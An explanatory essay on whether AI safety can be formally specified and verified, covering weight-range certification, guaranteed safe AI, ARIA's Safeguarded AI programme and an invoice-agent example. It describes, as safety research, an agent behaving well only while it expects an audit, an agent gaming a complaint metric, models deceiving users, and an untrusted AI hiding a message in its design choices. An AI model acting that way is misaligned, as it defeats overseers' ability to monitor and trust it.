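Researchers have begun to certify a range of weights before retraining, so that any update within the range is safe. Suppose a simple fraud filter multiplies an invoice's amount, in thousands of dollars, by a weight w and flags the invoice if the result is at least 10. The company wants it to keep flagging every invoice of 8,000 dollars or more, which it does if w is at least 1.25. If retraining produces w = 0.9, the company can set w to 1.25 instead, without needing to know which data or training method led to 0.9.

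Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for networks with many weights. Their method gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, and calculates the worst accuracy on an earlier task that any weights within those limits could produce. It widens the limits as far as the required accuracy allows, then moves the weights back inside them whenever a later update takes them outside. The calculation is the same kind of bound propagation that verifiers use for ranges of inputs.

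The guarantee rests on a sample of test cases, so it has a small chance of being wrong. With 10,000 fresh random cases, we can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the certified figure. This risk doesn't grow with each update, because one certificate covers every later update within the limits.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of images, hate speech and product reviews. It often matched or beat methods that try to preserve old skills but don't guarantee it. On one set of photographs, however, they updated only the network's last layer after the first task. The bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The certificates also cover only average accuracy.

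Instead of setting separate limits, Scrivens accepts any version whose weights lie within a certain distance of a verified starting point. In a test on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled versions within the allowed distance were safe. But that distance depended on an estimate of how quickly changes to the weights affect perplexity, so this wasn't a strict proof. Scrivens has strict bounds only for up to 17,408 parameters.

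Every accepted version also stays close to the starting point, so a million accepted updates may add up to very little improvement unless someone verifies a new starting point further away. The ball excludes many safe versions too. Of the 100 versions Scrivens sampled outside it, 92 were safe.

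## Can goodness be stated precisely enough to check?

In Scrivens's test on GPT-2, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. A computer can check that, but it isn't what people usually mean by safety. None of the methods described so far can establish that an AI system is good until somebody decides what "good" means. Rice's theorem, verifiers and the gate all need an exact definition or rule. Testing needs only an accountant's judgement, but two accountants may mark the same payment differently.

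### Intentions, actions and outcomes

A specification can be about what an agent intends, what it does, or what happens as a result. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, its intention is its internal decision, such as "pay this supplier what we owe". Its action is the instruction it sends to the bank. The outcomes include the money arriving and perhaps the supplier staying in business. Jilk argues that people care most about outcomes, and that some designs seem easy to verify only because the proof covers intentions but not actions or outcomes.

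Jilk illustrates this with a component inside a larger agent. The component reads everything the agent reads, and in each cycle it outputs "Good" or "Bad" to indicate which kind of action it chooses. Its specification requires it to always output "Good". A one-line program meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The rest of the agent can then respond to the word "Good" by sending 20,000 dollars without approval. The developers have proved that their agent has good intentions, but the proof doesn't restrict anything the agent does.

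Nobody would build this on purpose, but Jilk sees a milder form of the problem in layered designs, such as one that Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed in 2013. In these designs, one part makes decisions by logical rules, while other parts interpret the world and carry out the decisions. For the invoice agent, we might prove that the decision-making part never chooses to pay an invoice labelled "fraudulent", but that wouldn't prove that the language model labels the right invoices.

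The gate's proof is stronger because it is about the payments that leave the company. But it doesn't cover what they lead to or why the agent proposes them.

Suppose one agent pays small suppliers on time because its training made it give weight to their interests, and another does so only because it expects an audit. If they make the same payments on every possible input, no test or proof about payments can tell them apart, and no supplier will notice a difference. In practice, the company sees their payments on only a sample of inputs, so the motive matters because the second agent might start paying late when an email announces that audits have stopped.

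Specifying an agent's motives would mean referring to what goes on inside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. To verify that a chatbot meets this requirement, we would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internal workings.

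### Vague words

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that everything is "vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. Jilk tries to make the rule "never kill a human" precise. If the rule lists forbidden methods, such as weapons and poisons, the list will always be incomplete, and an agent with something to gain from a death will find a method that isn't on it. If the rule instead forbids the agent to cause a death, we have to define "cause", which means deciding how much risk counts and how indirect a contribution can be.

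Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of "harm" based on a causal model, which describes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The definition assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

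Suppose an outcome is worth 0.9 to a supplier if the agent pays after 30 days, and 0.6 if it pays after 60. The agent could have paid after 30 days but pays after 60. If prompt payment is normal in the trade, the default might be 0.8, so the late payment caused harm. If most customers pay even later, the default might be 0.5, so it caused no harm. The definition of harm is exact, but people can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different defaults. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to apply in a complex model of the world.

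Another option is to replace the vague word with something measurable. The company could count complaints from suppliers as a proxy for unfairness, and this might work well as long as nobody tries to reduce the number. But an agent trying to reduce it could pay the loudest suppliers first or make the complaint form hard to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The better an agent is at planning, the more accurate the proxy has to be.

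Vagueness matters less for rules that stay well away from the unclear cases. If the company requires payment within 20 days, which no supplier would call late, it needn't determine exactly when a late payment becomes harmful. Following such a rule is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding that kind of harm. Like a sound but incomplete verifier, the rule is too strict, because it also forbids some harmless delays.

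### Moral disagreement

People can also disagree about clear standards. Jilk's theorem applies to any suitable set of Good histories, but Jilk assumes that people have agreed on the kinds of outcomes they want. One manager might want the agent to pay the oldest invoice first, and another might want it to pay the smallest supplier first. Each rule is easy to check, but an agent can't always follow both, so people rather than a verifier have to choose between them.

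In *Dialogue*, a written debate from January 2026, Gabriel Alfour and David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss whether there is a single concept of goodness for people or machines to discover. Dalrymple believes there is, and that language models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour believes that neither humans nor language models have found one.

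Alfour tests the concept by asking whether it can settle live disputes, and soon disagrees with Dalrymple about abortion. Dalrymple says that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks but is extremely serious once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replies that for many people it has weight from the start, and doubts that the ability to survive makes such a difference. A specification could state either position precisely, so more precision wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

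Dalrymple's evidence about language models comes mainly from long conversations with them. He says in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Alignment with Awakening* that he can't transfer this evidence to other people. He also accepts that models still often try to deceive their users. Alfour adds that models give contradictory answers about good policies depending on the prompt. Even if Dalrymple is right, a model with good judgement isn't a specification that others can inspect. His 2024 paper ranks eight levels of specification by the safety they would provide, and ordinary-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI rank near the bottom.

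A program could instead try to learn people's standards from their choices, but even unlimited data may not determine those standards. If a manager always approves payments late on Fridays, the records can't show whether the manager prefers this or regrets it. The program has to assume something about how choices reflect preferences, and a small error in that assumption can greatly change what it learns.

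Specifying only what nearly everyone accepts may be enough. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* suggests starting with a partial list of desires with overwhelming support, such as people keeping some control over intelligent machines. This works best for prohibitions, because the duties that different people want to give a machine can conflict.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to prove things about outcomes, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

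- A *world model* describes what could happen after each action. Given the state of the world and an action, it returns a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of a certain kind of harm.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

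Suppose the company wants at least 99% of its payments to arrive within 35 days of the invoice. Its world model assumes that each bank transfer has at least a 99.5% chance of arriving within three days. If ordinary software sends every payment by day 30, each has at least a 99.5% chance of arriving by day 33, so the proof is short. The guarantee covers an outcome, money reaching suppliers, but it fails if the bank shuts down for a week.

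We can account for the chance that the world model is wrong, which accumulates like the risk from repeated changes to a system. If that chance is at most one in 10,000 each day, a system proved safe in the model has at least a 96% chance of staying safe in the real world for one year, and at least a 69% chance for ten. The daily figure has to come from evidence about the world, because it can't be derived from the proof.

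People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover each possibility, so nobody has to predict which will happen. This works well for the gate, because its proof holds whatever suppliers write. But a longer list allows fewer guarantees. If managers might approve anything, we can't prove that the company never pays a fraudulent invoice.

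### Objections and replies

Critics point out that a proof is about symbols, and that the world may not match them. Engineers used formal methods to check the logic of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but that didn't prove the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they will never crash, although manufacturers would have good reason to want one. A proof about a machine also applies only if the real machine has the same circuits as the one in the proof and no hidden changes, and someone has to inspect it physically to establish that.

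The objection is strongest in biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives as one example an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the relevant material does. Even perfect laws of physics wouldn't be enough because, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody would have to measure.

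They give three replies to the general worry that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still accurate. Second, to be a serious danger, an AI has to be able to plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

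The second reply is the weakest. An AI's knowledge of the world may be spread through weights that nobody can read, and a verifier can't use it in that form. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one that works. The third reply is correct, and it's a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that we can find assumptions that are both true and strong enough to prove what we want.

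A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, objects that people defend the approach's feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by talking about general AI systems that use natural language. A reader also asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. No definition of "exploit" seems likely to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion in every conversation.

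Dalrymple has since moved towards narrower specifications. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says that one could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, which would help against a virus, rather than try to verify that a genetic sequence isn't a virus. He adds that a world model needn't predict events in detail. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%.

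### The British programme in 2026

Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded one version of this approach, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

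In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency had moved the 18 million pounds for this work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

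The first applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme are in cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. One candidate is a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call open until July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in 2027, and Dalrymple expects useful tools for modelling the physical world by then, though that part was still theoretical when he gave the interview.

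Dalrymple describes keeping an untrusted AI in a sealed environment, where it designs something and proves that the design meets a specification. The aim is to prove this about the design, not to prove that the AI is safe. Ideally, the specification allows only one answer. If many designs for a mask were acceptable, the AI could hide a message in its choice among them, so the specification might need 50 tie-breaking rules to leave it no choice. An instruction such as "list the approved invoices by due date, then by invoice number" has only one correct answer, while "write a polite reply to this supplier" has many.

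Dalrymple guesses that tasks with such specifications produce 5–12% of GDP. He gives no calculation, so the figure shows only that an enthusiast for formal methods expects most economic work to fall outside this approach.

Better proof tools also make the specification more important. Ammann points out that when machines find and check the proofs, people mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore includes research on how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks.

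### Does the agent treat suppliers fairly?

Suppose the company wants to know whether its invoice agent treats suppliers fairly. Nobody can check this as stated, but we can replace it with narrower questions.

*Does the agent pay equal invoices in equal time?* Two invoices are equal if they have the same amount, arrival date, approval date and due date. The company can let a small scheduling program choose the payment day from these four facts alone, without receiving the supplier's name or storing anything between invoices. Equal invoices then always get the same payment day, because the same inputs give the same output. The company can prove this, and the proof also shows that an invoice would have got the same day if another supplier had sent it. A monitor couldn't enforce that last property, because it involves comparing separate runs. However, the proof covers only invoices that reach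 the scheduler with the right details, and the language model might overlook an email.

*Does the agent ever exceed the limit?* The gate prevents this, as before. This helps fairness a little, because no supplier can get a large payment without the approval that everyone else needs.

The company can test whether the agent makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of invoices, and 300 random trials without a mistake rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. But an agent with a low overall error rate can still be seriously unfair to one supplier. If a supplier sends 0.9% of all invoices, the agent could get every one of them wrong and still keep its overall error rate below 1%. To rule out an error rate above 1% for each of 30 suppliers separately, the company would need 9,000 trials without a mistake, or about 19,000 to be 95% confident about all 30 at once.

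| Narrower question | What the company can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent pay equal invoices in equal time? | prove it for the scheduler | invoices that the language model loses or misreads |
| Does it ever exceed the limit? | enforce it with the gate | smaller payments |
| Does it make mistakes on fewer than 1% of invoices? | measure it on a sample | mistakes that fall mostly on a few suppliers |

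An agent could satisfy all three and still treat suppliers badly. It might treat them equally by paying everyone 90 days late. The company could add a deadline, but other parts of fairness are harder to state. A small supplier may go bankrupt while waiting 30 days for money that a large one would hardly miss, and people disagree about whether fairness then requires treating both the same or giving the small one more help. The questions also leave out whether the agent listens when a supplier disputes a payment, whether the company used its size to impose the terms in the first place, and why the agent behaves as it does.

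### How much is a partial proof worth?

Jilk's advice to stop using words like "guarantee" about general AI is right for outcomes in the open world. Even a perfect proof relies on a world model that may be wrong and a specification that may leave out something important. Jilk adds that comparing AI systems with a standard of perfect safety distracts from the risks people can reduce.

Partial specifications are one way to reduce the difficulty of stating goodness precisely. For example, a proof that an agent never makes large unapproved payments doesn't show that the agent is good, but it rules out one way the agent could fail to be good. Dalrymple and colleagues give other examples that would be useful even if their larger programme fails, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Ammann cites practical evidence from HACMS, an American military research programme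 in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

Hatfield-Dodds, one of the approach's main critics, also supports using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified helicopter computer is harder to hack, but the proof doesn't cover where the pilot should fly. The invoice company could likewise announce that no payment above 10,000 dollars leaves through its gate without an approval in the log, and name the assumptions behind the proof, but it shouldn't guarantee that its agent is fair.
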